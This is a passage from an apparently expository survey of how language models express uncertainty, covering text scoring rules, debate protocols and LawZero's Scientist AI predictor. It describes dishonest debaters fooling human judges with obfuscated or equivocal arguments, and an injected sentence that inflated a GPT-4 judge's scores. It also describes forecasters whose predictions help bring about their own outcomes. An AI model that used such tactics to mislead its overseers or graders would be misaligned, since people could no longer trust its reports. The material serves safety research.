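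These experiments are dated because they used Llama 2, a model from 2023. Two later papers on longer texts are relevant to the method. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) made biographies more accurate by making doubtful claims less specific instead of attaching confidence to them. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested automatic scores for reviews, summaries and answers. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but they could give a text a higher score after it was rewritten without new information. A simulated reader may have similar weaknesses.

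### When vague wording costs something

Under Band and colleagues' reward, vague wording lowers the score only if it worsens a reader's forecast on a question that somebody asks. For example, one text might give the drug's 90% chance of easing symptoms and 20% chance of lowering mortality, while another reads "The new drug works well."

Suppose a patient and a specialist both take "works well" to mean that a drug has a 90% chance of easing symptoms. The patient also infers a 60% chance that it lowers mortality, while the specialist, who knows that such drugs rarely save lives, puts that chance at 20%. The table shows the average log score.

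| Text and reader | Question about symptoms | Question about mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities, either reader | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| "Works well", patient | −0.33 | −0.84 |
| "Works well", specialist | −0.33 | −0.50 |

The vague text incurs a penalty only when the patient has to answer the mortality question. If one question in ten is about mortality, the average penalty for patients is about 0.03, and a developer who trains only with specialists sees no penalty. Telling readers to ignore their own knowledge helps, because they then have to rely on the text for the information. But the developer still has to choose questions that represent what people will want to know.

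The reward also doesn't measure whether the sentences are true. If readers treat "I am certain" as 80%, a model that is 80% sure gets the highest expected reward by writing "I am certain". A false statement doesn't lower the reward if no question asks about it. The method also can't settle claims such as "the minister handled the crisis badly", which no precise question fully captures.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

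Different readers can also turn the same word into different numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the other expressions, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. When a model writes that side effects are unlikely, a patient may therefore assume a lower probability than the model assigns to that word. The gap may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

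Some people take "possible" to mean a probability near 0 and others near 50%, and averaging their answers hides this split. Suppose 29% of readers take it to mean 5% and the rest take it to mean 50%, which averages 37%. If the event has a 50% chance, a single reader who forecasts 37% loses 0.035 in expected log score compared with an accurate forecast. The mix of readers loses 0.24 on average, about seven times as much. A simulated reader that gives the average human number would therefore greatly understate the harm done by the word.

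Readers also interpret opposite terms inconsistently. The average probabilities that people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, so a typical person would infer a chance of success 15 percentage points lower from "success is likely" than from "failure is unlikely". For the models, the difference is about 4 points.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching expression, and then asked separately what number that expression stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. Band and colleagues' simulated reader was also a small model, but it was trained specifically for the task.

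The test presented each expression on its own and collected ten responses per model, so it did not measure the effect of context. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier work by Belem and others found that models assign a higher number to an expression when the accompanying statement agrees with their own knowledge. This effect was much larger in models than in people, so a model simulating a reader may use that knowledge even when instructed to ignore it.

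Writing "30%" instead of "unlikely" avoids most of these problems. Band and colleagues' model used both words and numbers.

### Scoring a text against a list of points

Text scoring rules compare a whole text with a trusted text on the same subject, so nobody has to prepare a question with a known answer. Wu and Hartline (2024) developed one, *ElicitationGPT*, for courses in which students review each other's homework. The trusted text is the instructor's review of the same homework.

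A language model first summarizes the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". It then reads each instructor review and records whether the review agrees or disagrees with each point. The frequency of agreement becomes the prior, which is the probability of agreement before seeing a particular piece of homework. The model then reads the student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned" for each point. A numerical scoring rule compares these records with the instructor's.

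Suppose the base case is correct in 80% of submissions. Under the "V-shaped" rule that Wu and Hartline use, the scores are as follows. (Their printed formula for the three-way version swaps the scores for the two kinds of wrong report, so the table follows the definition in a later paper on the same method.)

| Student's review | Base case is right | Base case is wrong | Average without looking |
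|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is right | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says it is wrong | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who has found the answer does best by reporting it, and the reward is largest for finding a rare mistake. Bluffing doesn't help a student who hasn't looked, because they get 0.5 on average whatever they write.

Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper if the language model reads perfectly and each student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. Without the second condition, a student can score highest by stating the opposite of what they think is more likely. For example, a student who thinks there is a 30% chance that the base case is wrong averages 0.56 for calling it wrong, 0.50 for leaving it out and 0.44 for calling it right.

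This may not matter much in peer grading, where the researchers found that reviews either took a definite position on a point or left it out, but it would matter for a language model meant to express partial confidence. A developer could use the Brier score with a probability for each point, but the model that reads the text would then have to interpret words such as "probably" correctly.

Wu and Hartline prove that even when the language model misreads the text, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't do better on average than by saying "I don't know". The model turns whatever the student writes into some list of reports, and no such list scores better on average than the prior, so manipulation doesn't help. The result doesn't ensure that informed students do best by being honest.

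*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), says that the score stays proper if the language model misreads any given report less than half the time. That condition looks too weak if some wordings are easier to misread than others. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and no verdict scores 0.5. The base case is wrong and a student says so, but the language model reads this as "right" 45% of the time, so the average score is 0.55. If the model also reads "wrong" into 45% of reviews that don't mention the base case, and reads no verdict into the rest, a student who leaves it out averages 0.725.

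Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on three university courses. Their most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points. Its ranking of the students correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's scores for their reviews. Asking GPT-4 directly for a score did better in two courses (0.84 and 0.73) and worse in the third (0.43). But ending a review with a sentence that told GPT-4 to be generous raised its direct scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also depends heavily on the model that reads and summarizes. With GPT-3.5, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in the first course and from 0.65 to 0.11 in the second.

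Some points matter more to an instructor than others, so Lu and colleagues fitted a separate proper scoring rule for each point to match the instructor's scores. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for a plain average of V-shaped rules. In one assignment, the fitted rules gave most weight to points about correctness and little to points about clarity.

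The best measure from Xu and colleagues (2026) penalizes generic text more directly. It breaks the trusted text into statements and asks a language model whether the new text supports them, then subtracts the support that the new text gives to statements from an unrelated text. "The method has some merit" could support a statement about almost any paper, so the two support scores tend to cancel out.

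The theory uses mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Rewriting a text without learning anything new about the subject can't increase its mutual information with the trusted text. But a language model has to estimate this quantity. If its estimates are off by at most ε, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε, but nobody knows ε for a new kind of manipulation. The tests therefore included rewriting claims in noncommittal language and exaggerating them. The new measure was the most robust overall, though it agreed less closely with human ratings than a language-model judge did.

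### Loosening a claim until it is likely enough to be true

Jiang and colleagues treat vagueness as a useful way to express uncertainty. A claim is at least as likely to be true as any claim that implies it, so a model that is uncertain of an exact date can give the year or the decade instead. Their method determines how specific the claim should be.

For each question, the model gives 100 answers, and a language model groups those with the same meaning. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the groups closest to it in meaning. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest. The paper explains why closeness matters with the question "When did Brexit happen?" Suppose the model answers "2020" 45 times, "2016" 30 times, "2019" 15 times and "2013" 10 times.

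| Claim | Sampled answers covered |
|---|---|
| Brexit happened in 2020 | 45 |
| Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020 | 60 |
| Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020 | 90 |
| Brexit happened between 2013 and 2020 | 100 |

The second step adds 2019 before 2016, even though 2016 is more common, because 2019 is closer to 2020 and makes a more natural claim. If a claim must cover at least 80 answers, the method chooses "between 2016 and 2020".

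A claim that covers 90% of a model's answers doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being true, because the model can repeat the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore check claims against known answers on one set of questions and choose a coverage level that keeps the error rate below a set limit. They use a statistical test to guarantee, with high probability, that the average error rate will also stay below that limit on new questions of the same kind. The guarantee doesn't give the probability that any particular claim is true.

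They tested this with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA's obscure questions. Accuracy rose as the claims became less specific. The limits on the error rate ranged from 95% down to 55%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only that at least 45% of the claims would be true. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower end, so the claims weren't much vaguer than the target required. The guarantee also held on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked badly, because the model often replaced a name with "someone".

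Jiang and colleagues report that a smaller model exceeds GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy on SimpleQA, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4o's precise answers were graded more strictly and GPT-4o wrote the smaller model's loosened claims. The new grading never penalizes generality. Under its instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a model gains by being vague, but not how much useful information readers lose.

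The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on 3,770 of these examples and used it to loosen individual claims in biographies. The proportion of true claims rose, although none of the training examples came from biographies. The method kept every claim instead of deleting the doubtful ones. The founding date of the United States stayed the same at every confidence level shown. "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" became "born in the year 1994" at a moderate level. At a higher level it became "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing and doesn't follow from the original claim. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts can't guarantee that each looser claim follows from the one before it.

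Band and colleagues' reward could measure how much this kind of loosening worsens a reader's forecast. Suppose the reader is asked for the year of Brexit, which was 2020. A reader who learns only that it happened between 2016 and 2020 might give each year 20%, for a log score of −1.61. A reader who adopted the probabilities from a text that gave 45% to 2020, 30% to 2016 and 15% to 2019 would score −0.80. If the question were only whether Brexit happened before 2025, the looser claim would be just as useful.

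## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities for steps of an argument

A reward based on a reader's forecast needs questions with known answers, but we never learn whether many claims are true. Suppose a model writes a long change to a company's software and says there is a 90% chance that it works as intended. Nobody has time to check every line, and a fault could stay hidden for years, so there is no known outcome to score the 90% against.

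*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue about such questions in front of a person, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions of debate, one model splits its claim into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they continue until only a small disagreement remains. The person might then only have to check which version of a library the company uses.

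This fails if the honest model can't find the faulty part. Say a dishonest model claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so both models know that one of the ten claims is false and neither knows which. The honest model has to guess and will probably challenge a true claim. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

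In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let the second model answer with probabilities instead of a guess. Their protocol first appeared in June 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

### The steps of a debate

One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

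1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims. A rule known in advance works out whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
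4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the last claim true or false.

### The estimator's payment

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. In each round the prover receives

weight × call × (result − q),

where q is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and the call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the result is the person's verdict, 1 or 0. In earlier rounds there is no verdict, so a program draws answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's new probabilities and applies the rule to them. On average, this tests whether the estimator is consistent. If it gave a claim 80% and its probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%, a prover that said "too high" gains 0.2 times the weight.

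The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. With four rounds and ρ = 4, they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The prover also gets an initial reward of 1/256 times the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.

This payment isn't a proper scoring rule, because a scoring rule depends only on the report and the outcome, and this payment also depends on the prover's call. If the call were fixed, the payment would be linear in q, and the estimator would do best by reporting 0% or 100%.

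The prover sees the estimator's reported probability before calling it too high or too low. Suppose both models assign the last claim a 60% chance of being true. If the estimator reports 90%, the prover can call it too high and gain 0.30 on average. If the estimator reports 60%, either call earns zero on average. The estimator's expected loss is |p − q|, where p is the probability both models assign to the claim and q is the probability the estimator reports, so its expected loss is zero only when it reports p.

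The result changes if the prover knows the answer and the estimator doesn't. The prover then always picks the right direction, and the loss becomes the absolute error |Y − q|. An estimator that believes the probability is 60% then minimizes its expected loss by reporting 100%.

In the prime-number example, neither model can identify which range contains a factor. If one of the ten claims is false, the estimator can report this and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The main claim then correctly gets 0%. If the prover picks a range and calls its 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average.

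### What the equilibrium result guarantees

The main results concern a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as it can. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. With four rounds and ρ = 4, a prover that always tells the truth earns at least 1/256 on average against any estimator, provided that it knows the answers and its arguments are stable in a sense explained below. If a prover answers only a share s of the questions correctly, some estimator can limit its average reward to about s/256. A prover that commits first therefore does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

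Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, or on more than 95% of questions when ε = 1%. The prover must know the answer to every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. When ε = 1%, each of these conditions may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

The guarantee covers the prover's answers, averaged over many questions. The estimator's probabilities only need to be good enough that the prover can't find a pattern in their errors, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the estimator reports what it believes.

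Finding such probabilities could take a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their upper bound on it includes the factor (256/ε)² in this example, or about 655 million for ε = 1%. The bound also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The estimator may need much less computation in practice, but the proof constructs the estimator with an optimization procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody could compute for hard questions. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not whether training would find one.

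### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose an argument has two independent steps, each with a 71% chance of being true, and people accept its conclusion if the chance that both are true is above 50%. That chance is 0.71 × 0.71 = 50.4%, so they accept it. If one step drops to 70%, the chance falls to 49.7% and they reject it. An argument like this is a poor basis for a decision when nobody can estimate the steps' probabilities to within one percentage point.

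The protocol tracks the conclusion's probability instead of a verdict, so a small change to one step can change that probability only a little. But small changes to many steps can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's distribution gives each subclaim the wrong answer with probability at most e, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρe.

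For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies found that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. An estimator can cast doubt on the majority while doubting each study as little as possible by saying that a random quarter of the favorable studies are wrong. Each of them then has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4. If the estimator doubts each study by only 5%, it can doubt the majority by at most 20%.

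A proof with 100 steps is far less stable, because one false step invalidates it. Suppose every step is true. The estimator can assign each step a probability of 99% using a joint distribution in which exactly one step is false. Each step's probability is then off by one percentage point, but the conclusion's probability is 0%, so ρ = 100.

If the protocol runs with ρ = 4 anyway, an honest prover can earn less than a dishonest one. In a two-round debate, for example, the opening payment is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose the prover correctly answers yes, but the estimator gives that answer a probability of 0%, so the opening payment is zero. The estimator then gives each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being true, on the assumption that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its 0% for the answer, so the prover earns nothing in the first round either. In the last round, the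 person confirms that the chosen step is true, and the prover earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Against the same estimator, it could have earned 0.0625 by wrongly answering no and never disputing a probability.

Without the stability assumption, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones are no longer guaranteed to win. This is because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an unstable false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that future protocols might leave mathematical subclaims to a program that checks formal proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

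### Objections and replies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version on the AI Alignment Forum. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting everything suspicious. She said the new protocol didn't solve her original examples, and Geoffrey Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, thought the result should matter more to people who hadn't realized that the problem was only about accepting good arguments.

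When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. This was a fair reading of the first version, in which Brown-Cohen and Irving had described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim supports, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. The 2026 definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so it admits such proofs, but the guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. Splitting a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times gives ρ = 2 and a guaranteed reward of 1/2,048, which is about as weak a training signal as checking one random step per debate.

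The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics, and that letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context also helps. He accepted that the argument fails if the prover is a much stronger model. The payment has the same limitation, because it becomes absolute error when the prover knows the answer and the estimator doesn't.

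Charlie Steiner worried about human judges with systematic biases. Suppose the judge accepts "the treatment helps 90% of patients" and rejects "the treatment fails to help 10% of patients". An estimator that gives both claims the same probability will disagree with the judge about one of them, and the prover can pick that one. If the estimator predicts the judge's verdicts instead, the prover can show that its probabilities are inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. The judge is the resolver here, and the theorem assumes that the judge's answers are correct.

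Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with trained models. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training method. The 2026 paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces a well-trained opponent. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained human judges and to require very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. Irving hoped to run more human experiments and build datasets of obfuscated arguments, because he thought later debate studies had been too weak to detect the problem.

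### Evidence that shares a flaw

The first version of the paper included a way to make arguments stable by supporting a claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each of nine independent pieces is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.09% of the time.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author says that no specialist has checked it, examines what happens when the pieces of evidence aren't independent. Suppose all nine pieces rely on one assumption that fails 10% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time too. Adding more evidence that relies on the same assumption doesn't lower that rate.

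A blind spot that affects only some of the pieces can be worse than this shared one, which the post describes as the worst case. If a flaw occurs 18% of the time and makes a random five of the nine pieces wrong, each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 18% of the time. The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrusting the vote if the correlation is too high. The author admits that a patient prover could first build up a clean record.

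The 2026 paper no longer includes the majority-vote theorem, and its definition of stability already allows for any correlation among the estimator's errors. For example, if nine true pieces of evidence support a claim, 10% doubt about each can create at most 18% doubt that most of them are true. This doesn't help if the evidence has a flaw that the human judge can't see, because the judge will then confirm the flawed evidence in the last round.

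### Words that change their meaning

In 2019 experiments at OpenAI, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, with one debater defending a wrong answer. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". "Its displacement" could mean the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase when the air escapes, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the combined displacement would make it spill, but that doesn't happen. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

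Each argument was limited to 250 characters, which was too short for the honest debater to explain the trick. The judge couldn't simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters also had to be brief and were often ambiguous too.

Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the statement, for example by asking whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that would defend that step. If it gives the same answer every time, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradictory answers.

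A program can easily copy a model, but people had to imitate the procedure by going back to an earlier point in the debate when an answer was surprising. Barnes and colleagues expected cross-examination to help but worried about evasive answers. They also suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because a debater would want to agree with its own copies but be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

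The judge decided whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with the other debater's objection added or without it, rather than whether the claim was true. This makes loosely worded claims easier to judge, but it can reward exaggerated probabilities. When an event that had a 90% chance happens, a debater who said 99% will look better than one who said 90%.

Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, and its formal model assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer from the start. The iceberg argument doesn't fit this assumption if its two subclaims are "the displacement increases" and "if the displacement increases, the water spills over". No single meaning of "displacement" makes both true, so the estimator gives each 50% and the conclusion 0%. The prover can then pick either subclaim, adopt the meaning that makes it true, say "too low" and gain 0.5. In a two-round debate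 with ρ = 4, the estimator loses least by giving 100% to everything, including the false conclusion. It then loses 1/16, so the prover earns as much as it would for a true claim.

One rule in the protocol could prevent this. In the last round, the prover must supply the facts behind the chosen claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so its answers can't depend on which subclaim it picked. If the meaning of "displacement" is one of those facts, the prover must commit to a single meaning, much as in cross-examination. The rule has no effect if the judge instead reads each subclaim in whatever sense makes it true.

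Vague claims are harder to fit into this protocol because the judge must finally return true or false. For "the minister handled the crisis badly", the models could debate what the minister knew and when, and a person could check the last step. But the protocol needs a rule, known in advance, that turns those findings into "badly" or "not badly", and whoever writes that rule decides what counts as handling a crisis badly.

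## Scientist AI: probabilities for statements put in context

In a debate, a person has to judge the last claim true or false. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system to estimate probabilities even for claims that nobody ever judges. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its main component, a predictor that takes a statement and a context, both in ordinary language, and returns a probability. The statement might be "the drug lowers mortality", and the context a description of the patients.

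LawZero calls the system Scientist AI and hopes that a model trained only to explain data will have no goals of its own, so that people could trust it to check whether another AI system's proposed actions are harmful.

### The posterior as a target

Each valid statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues call these statement-variables. One of their examples is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030".

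They then assume a prior P₀, which gives probabilities to different ways the world might work before anyone looks at the data. Each candidate is a causal model, a program that computes every variable from its causes and some random noise. They suggest a prior that favors shorter programs. Conditioning the prior on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior, and the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is

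Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor's answer, Q(y | x), should approximate this number. In the theory of scoring rules, an honest forecaster reports its own belief. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates Pₙ and ignores the effects of its answer. Such a predictor can still be wrong, because Pₙ can be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data.

The training objective must be zero when Q equals Pₙ and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues don't specify a formula, but the expected log loss would meet this requirement if we subtracted the expected loss of reporting Pₙ, because every other report has a higher expected loss.

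Nobody can compute Pₙ or draw outcomes from it for a realistic dataset. The log score on the recorded data isn't enough for training, because every record is a true statement, so a predictor that gave 100% to everything would have a perfect score. Training must also penalize inconsistency. For example, "Alice's diary for May 3 begins with 'Rain'" and "Alice's diary for May 3 begins with 'Sun'" can't both have a probability of 100%. Bengio and colleagues describe training as the removal of such inconsistencies but don't specify an algorithm.

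Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the log score to explain what it means for a predictor to have no preferences in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero. They argue that a classifier trained with the ordinary log score has no preferences, but one trained with double weight on one class does. If the log loss counts double whenever a statement turns out true, the best report for a probability p is 2p/(1 + p), so a predictor that gives the statement a 60% chance minimizes its expected loss by reporting 75%.

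### From a sentence to a training record

Ordinary text contains many false claims, so a model can't treat it as a list of facts. Contextualization rewrites the text as records that are true. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which states that a particular source said or wrote something at a particular time. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

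Suppose a drug company's press release contains the sentence "Our drug lowers mortality."

1. Contextualization turns it into the record "The company stated in a press release on March 3, 2026: 'Our drug lowers mortality.'" This is true even if the drug is useless.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that could help to explain the record. One of them must be the claim itself, "the drug lowers mortality". Another might be "the company needs to attract investors".
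3. The predictor gives these statements probabilities, and training adjusts them so that they explain this record together with the rest of the data.
4. A user can then ask how likely it is that the drug lowers mortality, instead of how likely a company is to say so.

Suppose the prior probability that the drug lowers mortality is 20%, and the company would publish the sentence with 90% probability if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. Bayes' rule then raises the probability only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48) = 27%. If an independent hospital, which would make the same claim with 80% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, also makes it, the probability rises to 75%. If a hundred websites that copy every press release then repeat the claim, the probability stays at 75%.

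Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about a large number of web pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, but a predictor trained on contextualized data would mainly learn about the people who make it. If this works, the predictor can give the claim a probability that is separate from the probability of its wording, which is what Evans asked for in 2021.

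The Explainer can also help the predictor answer a question by proposing several sets of relevant statements. The predictor estimates how likely they are and what follows from them, and the system averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, a proposed statement could be a sketch of a proof. The predictor supplies all the probabilities, so if these were perfectly consistent, the choice of statements wouldn't affect the average. A real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, so a poor choice could distort the answer.

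Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that factual records will be rare outside mathematics and science, so the predictor may not learn how to answer factual questions about, say, history. They reply that the Explainer must always include the claim itself, which gives the predictor practice in every subject. When an audience member at Bengio's talk worried that an attacker could plant false data, Bengio answered that only data known to be true would get the factual label. This protects against websites that publish false claims, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out attacks on the program that assigns the labels.

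### Statements without a definite answer

A valid statement has to describe a determinate property of the world. "Hello!" doesn't, and according to Bengio and colleagues, neither does "Red is the best color". Contextualization can turn these into "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", which are true or false.

They think this avoids taking sides on whether moral claims can be true, because everyone can agree that somebody said "torture is wrong". They also limit their accuracy argument to claims that are determinately true or false.

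"Sydney is expensive" is harder to classify. Recording that a newspaper printed it poses no problem, but the Explainer must also include the claim itself as a possible explanation. If the claim counts as a valid statement, its variable is 1 or 0 in every possible world, as if "expensive" had a hidden exact boundary. The probabilities of the claim and its negation must then add up to 100%, so the posterior can't express Field's idea that a borderline claim and its negation might both get low probabilities. If the claim doesn't count as valid, the system can predict who would call Sydney expensive but not whether it is. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization should achieve but give no algorithm for it, so they don't settle which sentences of this kind are valid.

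For ambiguous statements, the proposal requires "semantic coverage", which means that the predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out, and that any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in its answer. The proposal therefore rewrites unclear text in the training data as quotations, leaves sentences that make no claim out of the factual statements, and averages over the possible readings of the rest. "The new drug works well" would get 57% if the predictor gave the three earlier readings equal weight. The predictor has to infer the weights from how people use the words, because no resolver chooses them.

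In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio presented this as an advantage for safety. Other proposals need a mathematical definition of harm, which he considers essentially impossible to write, but his predictor could work with an ordinary description. If the description had several interpretations, he said, the probability would move away from 0 and 1, and the system would probably reject the request.

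The proposed guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Suppose "harm" means physical harm with 90% probability and emotional harm with 10%. Withholding the answer leaves a 1% chance of harm on either reading. Releasing it leaves the chance of physical harm at 1% but raises the chance of emotional harm to 90%. Whether the guardrail would withhold this answer depends on the threshold.

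| Meaning of "harm" | Chance if withheld | Chance if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Emotional | 1% | 90% | 6.8 |
| Average over both | 1% | 9.9% | 2.4 |

With a limit of 1, the system withholds the answer under the vague description. With a limit of 3, it releases an answer it would have withheld if the designer had written "emotional harm". Averaging makes the system more cautious than it would be under the harmless reading, but less cautious than under the harmful one.

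### What gives an unobserved statement its meaning

The training data doesn't label "the drug lowers mortality" as true or false, so something else has to connect the variable for that statement to the drug. Bengio and colleagues rely on what they call semantic anchoring. The same words appear in quotations, translations and contradictions, and the statement should also fit measurements such as death records. A variable that tracked the company's optimism would explain the press releases but not the deaths. An unusual meaning used only inside the network would also take more information to describe, so training should favor the ordinary one.

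This is an argument about what training will probably do. When asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings would drift, and he proposed tests to detect such drift. The 2026 paper suggests checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims.

Anchoring seems weaker for vague claims. "Sydney is expensive" and "most people would call Sydney expensive" explain nearly the same sentences. Death records can separate a drug's effects from its publicity, but no similar measurement separates these two statements. A predictor could pass every paraphrase test while treating the first statement as if it meant the second. Its probability for the first would then be another forecast of the average reader's verdict.

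Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a model to report information it holds when its training data don't contain the answer. Bengio and colleagues say they only partly solve this problem. Bengio argued that, with enough data and computation, the predictor might fail to report something it could work out, but it wouldn't confidently state a falsehood.

That argument applies only to claims whose truth follows from the data, so it doesn't cover most questions about the future. His solution is to ask about the posterior instead. "The posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is true or false given the prior and the data, even if nobody yet knows whether the harm will occur. We could do the same for "Sydney is expensive", but the precise statement would then be about the prior and the data and wouldn't tell us what "expensive" means.

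### Forecasts that help to bring about their outcome

Suppose a newspaper is about to publish the probability of a run on a bank. Publishing 50% would lead some depositors to withdraw their money and make the probability 50%, while publishing 90% would lead more of them to withdraw and make it 90%. Both forecasts would match the resulting probability, but their expected Brier losses would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A forecaster trained to minimize this loss would publish 90% and make the run more likely. The log score creates the same incentive, with expected losses of 0.69 and 0.33.

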